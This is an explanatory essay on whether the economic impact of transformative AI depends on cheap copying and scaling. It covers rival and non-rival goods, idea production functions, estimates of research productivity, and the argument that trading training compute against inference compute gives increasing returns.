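# Does the economic impact of transformative AI depend on whether it can be copied and scaled cheaply?

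## What it means to copy, run and scale an AI system

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence powerful enough to change the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. Such systems, if anyone builds them, would do much of the work that people now do, including scientific research. Many economists who expect a very large effect on growth point to how easily software reproduces. A human researcher takes decades to raise and educate, while a trained AI system is a computer file. The strength of this argument depends on whether "reproduce" means only copying the file or also running the system, which can be expensive even when copying costs almost nothing.

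In July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) announced a statement by economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, that calls for urgent preparation for the effects of much more powerful AI. Three of its organisers, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, describe in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* a shift to an economy in which intelligence is "easily reproducible and abundant". Intelligence could be easily reproducible without being abundant, because an AI system's files can be easy to copy while the chips and electricity needed to run them remain scarce.

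### Copying, running and scaling

Most of the terms defined here appear in the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026). A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets those numbers by exposing the model to very large amounts of data. Inference is the use of the trained model to produce output. Language models read and write text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Compute is the processing capacity of chips, which developers need for training, inference and experiments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "agent" to mean an AI that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight, for example by creating files or delegating work to other agents.

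Copying an AI system means duplicating its weights. Running it means operating one more instance, which is a separate session of the model working on its own task. Scaling it means increasing the number of instances in operation.

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model that can do a chemist's desk work. A university can download a copy for almost nothing, and the developer keeps the original. To run the copy, though, the university must buy or rent chips and pay for electricity for as long as the model is in use. Now suppose ten thousand universities each want a hundred instances in the same month. Copying is still cheap, but there may not be enough chips to run a million instances. The universities would then bid up the price of the available chips, and an instance that the first university could easily afford would become expensive for everyone.

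The cost of running one more instance can also differ from the cost per instance of scaling up. According to *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026), a chat service groups hundreds of unrelated users into one batch, so that they share the work of reading the weights from memory. One copy of the weights can therefore support hundreds of instances. Another user adds little to the cost until the batch is full, when the service needs more hardware. The low cost of adding one instance to a half-empty server is therefore poor evidence of what a million more would cost.

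The cost of a chat reply is a poor guide to the cost of an AI research worker, meaning one or more instances that do research tasks a person would otherwise do. Such a worker would normally be an agent. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes how agents repeatedly loop through reasoning, tool use and self-correction, using tokens each time, so they consume far more tokens than a model that answers once. The resulting cost in money has to be measured.

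### Rival and excludable goods

Economists call a chip a rival good and a file a non-rival one. A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents another's. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, gives the example of an hour of a doctor's time, because a patient who takes it leaves less for the others. A good is non-rival if any number of people can use it at once without using it up. One of Jones's examples is the formula for oral rehydration therapy, a mixture of water, salts and sugar that saves children from dying of diarrhoea. Each dose is rival, but the formula does not become scarcer as more parents use it.

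Excludability is a separate property. A good is excludable if its owner can keep people from using it, whether by a lock, a law or a technical device. The two properties combine freely:

| | Excludable | Non-excludable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | a hammer in a shop | fish in the open sea |
| **Non-rival** | a film behind a subscription | the Pythagorean theorem |

AI developers choose how excludable their weights are. Some publish them for anyone to download (an open-weight model), while others keep them private and sell access through their own interface (a closed model). In both cases the weights are non-rival, but the chips that run them are rival, since capacity used by one instance is unavailable to another.

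### Inputs, output and cost

A production function is an equation that gives the output a firm or an economy obtains from its inputs. Economists usually sort the inputs into capital, such as machines and buildings, and labour, the work of people, and add a term for technology. Take a bakery with this production function:

loaves per day = 10 × √(ovens × bakers)

A bakery with 4 ovens and 9 bakers makes 60 loaves. If the owner doubles both inputs, it makes 120. Returns to scale are constant when output grows in the same proportion as the inputs. Jones gives the usual reason to expect this, which is that a firm can double its output by building an identical factory across the street and staffing it identically. If the owner doubles only the ovens, output rises to about 85, because the same nine bakers now have twice as many ovens to tend. Economists call this diminishing returns to one input.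 Returns to scale are increasing when output grows by a larger proportion than the inputs. If the owner doubles the ovens and bakers and also finds a recipe that doubles what any given number of them can produce, the bakery makes 240 loaves, four times as many as at the start. A second bakery can use the recipe without inventing it again, and the economist Paul Romer built his theory of long-run growth on this property of ideas.

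Costs divide similarly into fixed and marginal costs. A fixed cost is the same however much a firm produces, and the marginal cost is the cost of making one more unit. If a studio spends $1 million on writing a game and $1 on delivering each download, the average cost is $1,001 for a thousand copies and $2 for a million. The Nobel Prize's *Integrating nature and knowledge into economics* (2018), a popular account of Romer's work, describes goods based on ideas as usually having a large fixed cost for the first blueprint and a small marginal cost for each reproduction.

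Training an AI system is a large fixed cost, and each additional copy of the weights is nearly free. Running the system adds a continuing cost, because every instance uses chips and power for as long as it works. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* calls inference the dominant cost of deployed AI. It cites two large commercial deals and has no measurements of its own, so it is better evidence that the industry is spending heavily on inference than that inference is the largest cost.

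An elasticity is a ratio of two percentage changes. If the price of running an instance fell by 10% and firms responded by running 20% more instances, the elasticity of demand would be 2 (economists often leave out the minus sign).

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. If wages rise by 10% relative to the price of machines, and firms respond by using 5% more machines per worker, σ is about 0.5. Its importance for AI lies in what happens when one input becomes plentiful and the other does not. Start with one unit of machines and one unit of labour that together produce one unit of output, give the two inputs equal weight in a standard production function, and then add machines while labour stays fixed:

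| σ | Output with 10 times the machines | Output with 100 times the machines |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10.00 |
| 2 | 4.33 | 30.25 |
| perfect substitutes | 5.50 | 50.50 |

If the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour (σ) is 0.5, output never reaches 2, however many machines the firm buys, because the scarcer input limits it. At σ = 2 there is no such limit. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, put the elasticity between capital and labour today at no more than 1. If AI instances are a form of capital, even a very large number of them could therefore add little to output, unless AI also raises the elasticity.

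### Level effects, growth effects and acceleration

The gains an economy gets from a new technology can look similar at first but differ greatly later. A level effect is a one-time rise in income that doesn't change the later growth rate. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate. Acceleration means that the growth rate keeps rising. The table shows four economies that each start with an income of 100.

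| | After 10 years | 20 years | 30 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth of 2% a year | 122 | 149 | 181 | 221 |
| Level effect: a 10% gain at the start, then 2% a year | 134 | 163 | 199 | 243 |
| Growth effect: 4% a year | 148 | 219 | 324 | 480 |
| Acceleration: 2% a year, with the rate doubling every decade | 122 | 180 | 390 | 1,719 |

The level effect is worth having, but the gap stays at 10% permanently. After 40 years, the growth effect leaves the economy with more than twice the income it would otherwise have had. A lead of four percentage points instead of two would make it almost five times richer, according to the Nobel Prize. The accelerating economy is the hardest to recognise, because for the first ten years it looks the same as the economy with no gain, and after twenty it is still behind the one that grows at 4%.

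Growth statistics can also make a level effect look like a growth effect. If the 10% gain arrives gradually over five years, growth runs about two points faster during those years and then falls back, so an observer in the third year could easily mistake the gain for a lasting increase in growth. Cheap copying on its own is likely to produce this pattern. Output rises as firms adopt a finished model, but the gain stops growing once every firm that can use the model has it. Any longer-lasting increase in growth has to come from what the instances go on to do, such as producing new ideas or helping to build more machines.

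Fast growth is also different from accelerating growth. An economy that grows by 30% every year doubles in less than three years, but its growth rate is constant. Trammell and Korinek illustrate acceleration with robots that double in number one year and triple the next. "Explosive growth" usually means that the growth rate keeps rising, but Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) applies the term to any growth of world output above 30% a year.

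Arguments for acceleration generally rest on a feedback loop, in which more of something today causes more of it tomorrow, but a loop can be too weak to produce acceleration. Davidson points out that more capital yields more output, which pays for more capital, yet in standard models this loop cannot sustain growth by itself because each added machine contributes less than the one before.

### When AI counts as transformative

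Authors use "transformative AI" to mean different things. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. A longer definition in the same essay lists several ways to qualify, only some of which include a cost condition. AI that can do the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs qualifies only if it does them for roughly what human workers would cost, but there is no such condition for AI that can perform all the functions of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition.

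In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) compared four published definitions of transformative AI and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. They asked writers to say which scale of change they mean, because the scale varies. Nuclear weapons transformed one domain, electricity changed daily life across many, and the industrial revolution changed the course of growth.

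Economists have tried to define transformative AI more exactly by setting a threshold for growth. According to Davidson, the researcher Ajeya Cotra requires AI that drives world output to grow at about 20 to 30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets a lower threshold, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). It requires total factor productivity, which is output per unit of all inputs combined, to grow at least three to five times as fast as its historical average. An AI that quadrupled productivity growth would meet that threshold but could fall far short of Cotra's. Trammell and Korinek instead call AI transformative once it makes capital a close enough substitute for labour that capital alone can drive growth.

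Another option is to count automated tasks, but Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024) acknowledge a drawback in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, an early draft of their agenda. The set of tasks that people do changes as machines take tasks over, and machines have probably already taken over more than 80% of the tasks people did in 1800.

Defining transformative AI by its outcome makes it hard to ask whether that outcome depends on cheap copying. Under Cotra's definition, an AI that became too expensive to scale, and so never moved world output, would not be transformative, and the answer would follow from the wording. The same problem affects the "country of geniuses in a data center", a popular image from Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, that Agrawal and colleagues gave to the contributors to their volume. The image describes millions of systems, each working 10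 to 100 times faster than a person, which presupposes the chips and power to run them. Trammell and Korinek define artificial general intelligence (AGI) by ability instead, as the ability to perform all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. This definition leaves open how many instances anyone can afford to run.

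## How non-rival ideas drive growth, and why growth has stayed steady

Lasting growth needs a continuing supply of new ideas as well as the spread of existing ones. According to Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even though far more people now work in research than at the start. Economists have two main explanations for why the extra researchers have not sped up growth, and these lead to different forecasts of what a very large increase in research effort would do.

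### Why ideas give increasing returns

Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, imagined a firm that spends 10,000 engineering hours designing a 20-megabyte disk drive. With a $10 million factory and 100 workers, the firm then makes 100,000 drives a year, which hold 2 million megabytes in total. (Romer's text has 2 trillion megabytes, which must be a slip for 2 trillion bytes.) The table shows what happens as the firm doubles its inputs.

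| | Hours spent on the design | Factories | Workers | Storage made per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10,000 | 1 | 100 | 2 million megabytes |
| Twice the factories and workers | 10,000 | 2 | 200 | 4 million megabytes |
| Twice the design work as well | 20,000 | 2 | 200 | 6 million megabytes |

A second factory with another 100 workers can use the same design, so output doubles. If the firm had instead spent 20,000 hours on the design and come up with a 30-megabyte drive that the same factory could make, doubling every input would triple output.

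Romer put the argument in general form. Let A stand for ideas, X for all the rival inputs, and F(A, X) for the output they produce. Building an exact copy of the factory doubles output, so F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X), which is constant returns to the rival inputs. If better ideas also raise output, then F(2A, 2X) must be greater than 2F(A, X), which is increasing returns to ideas and rival inputs together. The first equation holds only if X includes every rival input, such as land and raw materials. A country may be unable to double its land, but Romer argued that this limits what the country can do and does not change how output depends on the inputs.

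He contrasted a design with a skill, such as the ability to add. A person who can add can work in only one place at a time, and teaching a second person takes as many resources as teaching the first. The skill is also lost when the person dies, while a design can outlive its inventor.

Increasing returns matter for living standards because many people can use the same idea at once. Jones points out that giving a million workers a computer each takes a million computers, but someone has to write a spreadsheet program only once for all of them to use it. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, but on the number of machines per worker. A larger population can produce more ideas for everyone to use.

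Increasing returns also make it hard to pay for design. If disk drives sold for what it costs to make one more, the revenue would cover the factory and the wages but not the 10,000 hours of design. A firm will pay for design work only if it can charge more than this production cost, which requires some power to keep competitors from using the design. In Romer's model, each innovating firm therefore has a monopoly on its own product.

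### The idea production function

A theory of growth also needs an equation for how research produces new technology. In Romer's model, and in many later ones, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the amount of research. Doubling the number of researchers would double the growth rate for as long as the number stayed doubled, so a government could raise growth permanently with a permanent research subsidy.

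Charles Jones pointed out that this prediction had already failed. In the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Jones (1995) showed that the number of scientists and engineers in research had risen exponentially while growth rates had shown no upward trend. Jones (2002) reported that the share of US workers in research and development rose from about 0.25% in 1950 to more than 0.75% in 1993.

In a second paper, in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Jones (1995) proposed a change to Romer's model that removes the failed prediction. Its central equation, the idea production function, can take this form:

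rate of new ideas = L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the stock of ideas, or the level of technology. L is research effort, which economists usually measure by the number of researchers. The parallelisation penalty, λ, measures how much researchers duplicate one another's work when many of them work at once. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries. At λ = 0.75 they make only 1.7 times as many. The last symbol, β, measures how quickly further improvement gets harder as technology advances. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the number of new ideas into a growth rate:

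growth rate of technology = L^λ × A^(−β)

The table shows how much growth a fixed number of researchers would produce after technology has doubled, compared with before.

| β | Growth from the same researchers after technology has doubled |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% of its earlier rate |
| 0.2 | 87% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3.1 | 12% |

Romer's version is the case β = 0, in which technology can advance forever without progress getting any harder. At β = 1, researchers add the same amount to technology each year, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing total. When β is above 1, the yearly additions themselves shrink.

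The long-run growth rate follows in a few steps. Growth is steady when L^λ × A^(−β) stays constant, and this happens only if L^λ and A^β grow equally fast. If research effort grows at a rate g_L, then L^λ grows at λ × g_L. If technology grows at g_A, then A^β grows at β × g_A. Setting the two equal gives

g_A = λ × g_L ÷ β

With λ = 1, β = 3.1 and research effort growing by 4.3% a year, technology grows by about 1.4% a year. If research effort grew by only 1% a year, technology would grow by 0.3%. If the number of researchers stopped growing, technology would still advance, but its growth rate would decline towards zero.

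This result depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, not on how many there are. Since the share of people who do research cannot rise above 100%, research effort can grow in the long run only as fast as the population, unless something other than people can do the research. Economists call such models semi-endogenous because research produces growth inside the model, but the long-run rate depends on population growth, which comes from outside. In *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), which keeps this structure, saving and the resources that go to research change the level of income and the path towards it, while sustained growth depends on population growth and the parameters of idea production.

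In a semi-endogenous model, a one-time increase in the number of researchers permanently raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate, though growth can stay elevated for a long time. If technology grows by 1% a year, λ is 1 and the number of researchers doubles overnight, growth jumps to 2% and then gradually falls back to 1%. According to Jones's 2021 calculations, half of the increase in growth is gone after 14 years if β is 3, but only after 203 years if β is 0.2. With β at 3, the level of technology ends up about 26% higher than it would have been.

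A country's growth depends on the ideas of researchers worldwide. Jones notes that nobody thinks Singapore or Luxembourg grows only through the ideas of its own researchers, so comparing population growth with income growth country by country would be a poor test of the theory.

### How quickly ideas get harder to find

Most of the literature takes its estimates of β from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The working-paper version (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) calculates research productivity in each case by dividing the growth rate by the number of "effective researchers". That number is research spending divided by the wages of highly educated workers, so that a pay rise for scientists doesn't count as an increase in research. If Romer's version were right, research productivity would be constant.

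It fell in almost every case. The table gives the main results from the working paper, with ranges where Bloom and colleagues made two estimates for a crop.

| | Period | Change in research productivity per year | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 |
| Computer chips (transistors per chip) | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 |
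| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | −4.4% to −7.3% | 3.8 to 6.3 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −3.3% to −6.1% | 3.7 to 6.8 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | +1.3% to −3.4% | −0.9 to 2.5 |
| New types of drug | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | no estimate |
| Sales of listed firms | three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 |

Research on cancer and heart disease also became less productive, by 0.6% to 10.1% a year depending on the disease and on how research was counted. Research became more productive in only one of the table's estimates, which is one of the two for cotton. The published version lowers β for the whole economy from 3.4 to 3.1.

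At a decline of 5.3% a year, research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant. Its research effort grew 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, or by 4.3% a year, doubling only about every 16 years. Over the same period, total factor productivity growth fell by a little less than half. "Steady" therefore describes growth in income per person fairly well, but slightly overstates how steady growth in technology has been.

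Research productivity can fall quickly even when β is low, as it did for computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, and by the end of the period each doubling took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But chip technology was also advancing by 35% a year. Research productivity fell 7% for every 35% of progress, which gives a β of 0.2, far below the figure for the whole economy. Research on chips became less productive so quickly because firms put so much effort into it.

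These estimates depend on the definition of an idea. Bloom and colleagues define it as a constant percentage improvement, and they acknowledge that a more accurate title for their paper would have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Their measure of effort also leaves out research done abroad, and Jones suspects that the official figures miss much of the effort that goes into starting new firms.

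A more serious difficulty in forecasting the effect of AI is that the historical data cannot separate β from λ. If λ is 0.75 instead of 1, the estimate of β for the whole economy falls from 3.1 to 2.4, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Both pairs of numbers imply nearly the same long-run growth, because λ ÷ β is about 0.3 in each, but they imply different responses to sudden changes. A tenfold rise in research effort within a year would at first multiply the growth rate of technology by 10 if λ is 1, and by 5.6 if λ is 0.75. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also considers an extreme alternative in which ideas do not get harder to find, but growth rises only with the logarithm of research effort. Going from a thousand researchers to a million would then only double the growth rate. Research effort in the United States has risen gradually, so its history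 is weak evidence about the effect of such a jump.

Other economists dispute that ideas are getting harder to find. *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024) reviews two such studies. Ang and Madsen used data on 26 countries from 1870 to 2010 and obtained an estimate equivalent to a β of almost exactly zero. Klüppel and Knott found values slightly below zero, which would mean that past discoveries make further percentage gains easier. They agree that aggregate research productivity has fallen, but suspect that firms have become worse at organising research and now do too much research relative to development. Bloom and colleagues also mention that established firms may be doing more research just to defend their market position. If explanations like these are right, some of the decline comes from how firms manage research rather than from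 the technologies themselves, as a high β would imply, and better management could reverse it.

### What has kept growth steady

In the semi-endogenous account, US growth has stayed close to 2% because research effort rose while research productivity fell. Population growth was only a small part of the reason. Jones (in the 2021 paper) divides the growth of US income per person since the 1950s as follows:

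| Source of growth | Percentage points per year |
|---|---|
| A larger share of people doing research | 0.7 |
| More education | 0.5 |
| Better allocation of workers and capital | 0.3 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
| Total | 2.0 |

The figures come from what Jones calls a back-of-the-envelope calculation. He assumes the strength of increasing returns instead of estimating it, and takes a tentative number for better allocation from one study of falling discrimination against women and Black Americans.

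Every source in the table except population growth has a limit. Time in school rose by almost a year per decade during the twentieth century, but people cannot spend their whole lives in education, and graduation rates have levelled off since the 1990s. For the same reason, better education can make up for having fewer researchers only up to a point. The share of people who work, or who do research, can't rise forever either. Once these sources are exhausted, only the 0.3 points from population growth remain, and many countries expect their populations to shrink. Almeida and colleagues cite a later calculation by Jones in which world growth falls to zero within 85 to 250 years if the population shrinks by 1% a year.

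So the theory gives little reason to expect 2% growth to continue by itself. In this theory, the past century was a long transition in which countries moved a growing share of their people into education and research.

### The older loop between ideas and people

Before the nineteenth century, economic growth increased the population. Better farming produced more food, which supported more people, who had more ideas. Davidson uses this feedback loop to explain why growth in world output has sped up so much over the long run. In the historical series he cites, growth first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. His colleague David Roodman fitted a simple curve to the same data. The curve reaches infinite output in 2047, a sign that the pattern cannot continue indefinitely.

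The loop makes growth accelerate only if population responds strongly enough to technology. Suppose a 1% improvement in technology supports m% more people, and a constant share of them do research. Under the idea production function, growth then accelerates when λ × m is greater than β. With λ at 1 and β at 3.1, a 1% improvement would have to support more than 3.1% more people. This is possible because the extra people would grow some of their own food, but it is a demanding condition. If it did not hold, β must have been lower in the past than in the United States since 1930.

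The best-known evidence for the loop is Michael Kremer's 1993 paper *Population Growth and Technological Change*, which uses estimates of world population going back a million years. If technology limits the number of people and people produce technology, a larger population should grow faster than a smaller one. Kremer found this pattern for most of history. He also compared regions that lost contact with one another when the seas rose at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, Europe, Asia and Africa together had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia and then Tasmania, the same order as their size.

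Neither test is very secure. The ranking of four regions could have other explanations, such as Europe and Asia having more animals suitable for farming. In the population series, scholars reconstruct figures for dates like 5000 BCE from archaeological remains and from assumptions about how many people a given way of life could feed. If those assumptions already link population to technology, the series will show that link even if it didn't exist. Two jumps, one when farming began and one when industry did, could also produce data that resemble a smooth acceleration. Davidson gives more weight to the recent period of steady growth when forecasting the near future, because its data are better, and more weight to the long series over longer horizons.

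The loop broke in the late nineteenth century, which Davidson dates to about 1880. As incomes rose in the richest countries, families began to have fewer children (the demographic transition). Extra output still paid for machines and research, but it no longer produced more people, and machines and technology alone could not keep growth accelerating. Growth in the leading economies has been roughly constant since about 1900, as the theory implies. But economists already knew this when they built the theory, so the match is weaker support than a successful forecast would be. Davidson's main argument for explosive growth is that AI systems that replace human researchers could restore the loop, because output can pay for more of them.

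### Models in which the number of researchers does not matter

The rival explanation for why research effort has risen without speeding up growth doesn't require ideas to get harder to find. Several economists developed it in the late 1990s, including Young in *Growth without Scale Effects*. Their "second-wave" endogenous growth models start from the observation that a larger economy also makes more kinds of products.

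Suppose a country has 1,000 researchers working on 10 products, or 100 per product. If the population, the number of researchers and the number of products all double, each product still has 100 researchers and improves at the same rate as before. Consumers gain once from the wider choice, but the extra researchers don't make growth permanently faster. New products appear because, as Romer pointed out, an innovator needs a monopoly to recover the cost of an invention, and a new product is a way to get one.

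Bloom and colleagues studied individual products largely to test this idea. If growth depends on the number of researchers per product, research on corn or computer chips should not have become less productive, but it did. They acknowledge that the second-wave view could still hold if all the extra research went into improving existing products while a constant number of researchers kept inventing new ones at a constant rate. They think this is unlikely, because it is hard to see why that number would stay constant as the population grew.

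Trammell, in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, reports a stronger reply from Aghion and colleagues. Even if every product becomes harder to improve, entrepreneurs can switch to new products that still have plenty of room for improvement. Research productivity could then fall in corn while staying constant in the economy as a whole. Trammell concludes that the evidence has not settled the dispute. His best guess is that the growing difficulty of finding new ideas explains most, but not all, of the long decline in progress per researcher.

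He also found a problem in almost all second-wave models. In these models, a fixed number of researchers per product is enough for exponential growth. If a country stopped making half its products and moved their researchers to the other half, each remaining product would have twice as many researchers and improve faster. In the models, the larger quantities of the remaining products more than make up for the lost variety, so the faster the country cut its range, the better off it would be. Taken literally, most of the models imply it could produce infinite output in almost no time. Any government or large firm could have tried a milder version of this policy, and it's hard to believe they all overlooked such an enormous gain.

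The choice between the two theories matters most if research effort rises sharply. In a semi-endogenous model, ten times as many researchers make technology grow faster until new ideas become so hard to find that growth slows again, though faster growth can last if the number of researchers keeps multiplying. In a standard second-wave model, ten times as many researchers eventually spread out over ten times as many products, and the growth rate returns to where it was. In that model, cheap and plentiful AI researchers would mostly increase the variety of products.

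Trammell sees two ways to repair the second-wave models, and neither leads to that modest outcome if machines take over all work. The first is to assume that extra researchers on a single product soon become almost useless. Perhaps no team, however large or brilliant, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. Technology would then improve at a limited rate regardless of the number of researchers, but robots could still build more robots, and better technology would let them do so ever faster. The economy's growth rate would keep rising without limit, though possibly quite slowly.

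The second is to accept that economies have wasted most of their research on needless variety. If so, AI researchers that coordinated well enough to focus on a few products could produce extremely fast growth, even if they were no smarter or more numerous than the human researchers of several generations ago. Trammell considers this option much less plausible than the first.

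## Whether an AI researcher is an idea, a machine or a worker

Growth theory treats ideas, machines and workers differently, and an AI researcher resembles all three. Its weights are a non-rival design, the chips that run it are capital, and the research it does is labour, like the work scientists sell to their employers. Economists who put AI in different categories can make very different forecasts, even when they agree about how ideas drive growth.

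### What each classification predicts

*GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation from the research group Epoch AI, treats an AI system's weights as a non-rival idea that training produces at a fixed cost. If AI were only an idea, a finished system would raise the level of output, but growth would fall back unless developers kept producing better systems. Ideas still spread faster than machines. In *GATE*, better software raises the output of every chip already in use, but a better chip design helps only the chips made afterwards.

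*AI and the Economy* (2026) classes AI as capital. The growth this predicts depends on how easily machines replace people. While the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1, extra machines add less and less. Trammell and Korinek work through the opposite extreme, in which machines can do everything that workers do:

output = A × machines + B × workers

Here A is the number of new machines that each machine can build in a year. If A were 0.3, the number of machines would grow by 30% a year, provided that machines never wore out and all output went into building more of them. Even if technology never improves, machines that build machines make the economy grow exponentially, and workers' share of income falls towards zero.

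Other authors count AI systems as workers. Eth and Davidson (2025), in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, expect that soon after AI can do all AI research, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a single list of research tasks that either human researchers or copies of the best AI model can do. AI then adds to L, the research effort in the idea production function.

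The long-run effect of adding such workers can be small. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines can do research but production still needs people. The machines raise the growth rate of technology from λ/β to λ/(β − λ) times the rate of population growth. If λ/β is one third, as Bloom and colleagues' estimates suggest, and the population grows by 1% a year, technology growth rises only from 0.33% to 0.5% a year. The increase is limited because the supply of machines for research grows with output, and output still depends on the number of people.

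Growth could be much faster for a while as chips move into research. Trammell and Korinek estimate that software as capable and efficient as the human brain would let the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. They also expect this much extra research to help machines become able to do all other work sooner.

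These classifications describe different parts of the same system, so a forecast can go wrong by applying a property of one part to the whole. *AI and the Economy* contrasts AI, which can serve large numbers of users at once, with conventional capital, which is often limited by physical capacity. The contrast holds for the weights, but physical capacity limits chips as much as it limits a power station. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* avoids this mistake by holding the stock of compute fixed, which limits the number of AI workers. However, it covers only the compute that runs those workers, so it can't show whether a shortage of compute for training or experiments would hold them back.

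### Train once, deploy many

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, writing for Epoch AI in March 2025, argued that combining non-rival weights with rival chips is enough to produce increasing returns. A developer can spend far more on training one model than anyone could spend on educating one person, because the developer can run as many copies of the model as its chips allow. Developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips, while each copy needs a few dozen to run.

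Let T be the compute that goes into training a model, I the compute that goes into running it, and f(T, I) the resulting output, such as lines of code of a certain quality. The argument needs two assumptions:

- **Copies add up.** Twice as much inference compute runs twice as many copies and produces twice as much output. So f(T, I) = g(T) × I, where g(T) is the output per unit of inference compute.
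- **Inference can replace training.** A developer can cut training compute by a factor of x and keep output the same by raising inference compute by a factor of x^c. So f(T, I) = f(T/x, I × x^c).

Since x can be any number, set it equal to T. The trade-off then gives f(T, I) = f(1, I × T^c). Because copies add up, this equals g(1) × I × T^c, and g(1) is a constant. Output is therefore proportional to

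I × T^c

If a developer doubles both kinds of compute, output rises by a factor of 2^(1+c), which is 4 when c is 1. Erdil and Besiroglu illustrate this with four models, with compute here in units of 10^26 operations:

| | Training | Inference | Total compute | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Model B: twice the copies of A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Model C: twice the training of A | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
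| Model D: twice both | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The value of c comes from studies of how developers trade off training compute against inference compute. For example, a developer can train a smaller model on more data than usual, which takes more training compute but, as Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* explains, reduces the compute needed to produce each token. A developer can also save training compute by having a weaker model reason at length, or try many times and keep the best answer. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) examined five such techniques in Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference*. As a rule of thumb, each technique reduced one kind of compute by about a factor of ten and increased the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten.

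The value of c varies a good deal from case to case. For one language model, 100 times more training cut inference by a factor of 10, so c is 0.5. For a system that writes computer programs, cutting training by a factor of 10 required about 30 times more inference, so c is 1.5. Doubling both kinds of compute would multiply output by 2.8 in the first case and by 5.7 in the second. Any positive c gives increasing returns, so the argument doesn't depend on a precise estimate.

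A newer estimate is also close to 1. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, estimates that cutting training compute tenfold takes 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute. In the paper's worked example, a test of difficult science questions, models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens to match a score that the more heavily trained models reached with 111,300. That is about 14 times as many tokens, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. The ratio in compute is probably lower still, because models with less training tend to be smaller and use less compute per token.

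Training people offers no such returns, because each person has to be trained separately. If an extra year of study makes an engineer more productive, giving it to a million engineers takes a million years of study. A longer training run for an AI system happens once and improves every copy. Romer uses the ability to add as an example of a rival skill, but when an AI system has that skill, anyone can copy it like a design.

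Human economies also have increasing returns, since more people make more discoveries. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that an AI workforce would have this source of increasing returns as well as its own. They also show that if AI systems could make chips, each doubling of the stock of chips would speed up the next, and growth would accelerate.

### Where the formula stops holding

In practice, developers can trade training for inference only within a limited range, whereas the second assumption sets no limit. Villalobos and Atkinson think that combinations of techniques can save a factor of 100 to 1,000 at most. Ruiloba Portilla finds that scores stop rising after a certain number of tokens for models released in every period since 2024. The tradeoff also depends on the task. On a test of scientific programming, the larger of two related models gained about five times as much from each extra token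 as the smaller one, but on another test the smaller model gained more.

However, the trade-off still gives increasing returns if it works only over a limited range. Suppose c is 1 and the trade-off works only while the ratio of training to inference compute is between 0.1 and 10. A developer with 100 units of each starts by running a tenth as many copies, which reduces inference to 10 units and cuts output by a factor of 10. It then trades training for inference, which leaves 10 units of training and 100 of inference without changing output. Finally, it again runs a tenth as many copies, which leaves 10 units of each. The developer now has a tenth of its original compute and produces a hundredth of its original output, and the ratio never left the permitted range. In reverse, the same steps turn ten times the compute into a hundred times the output.

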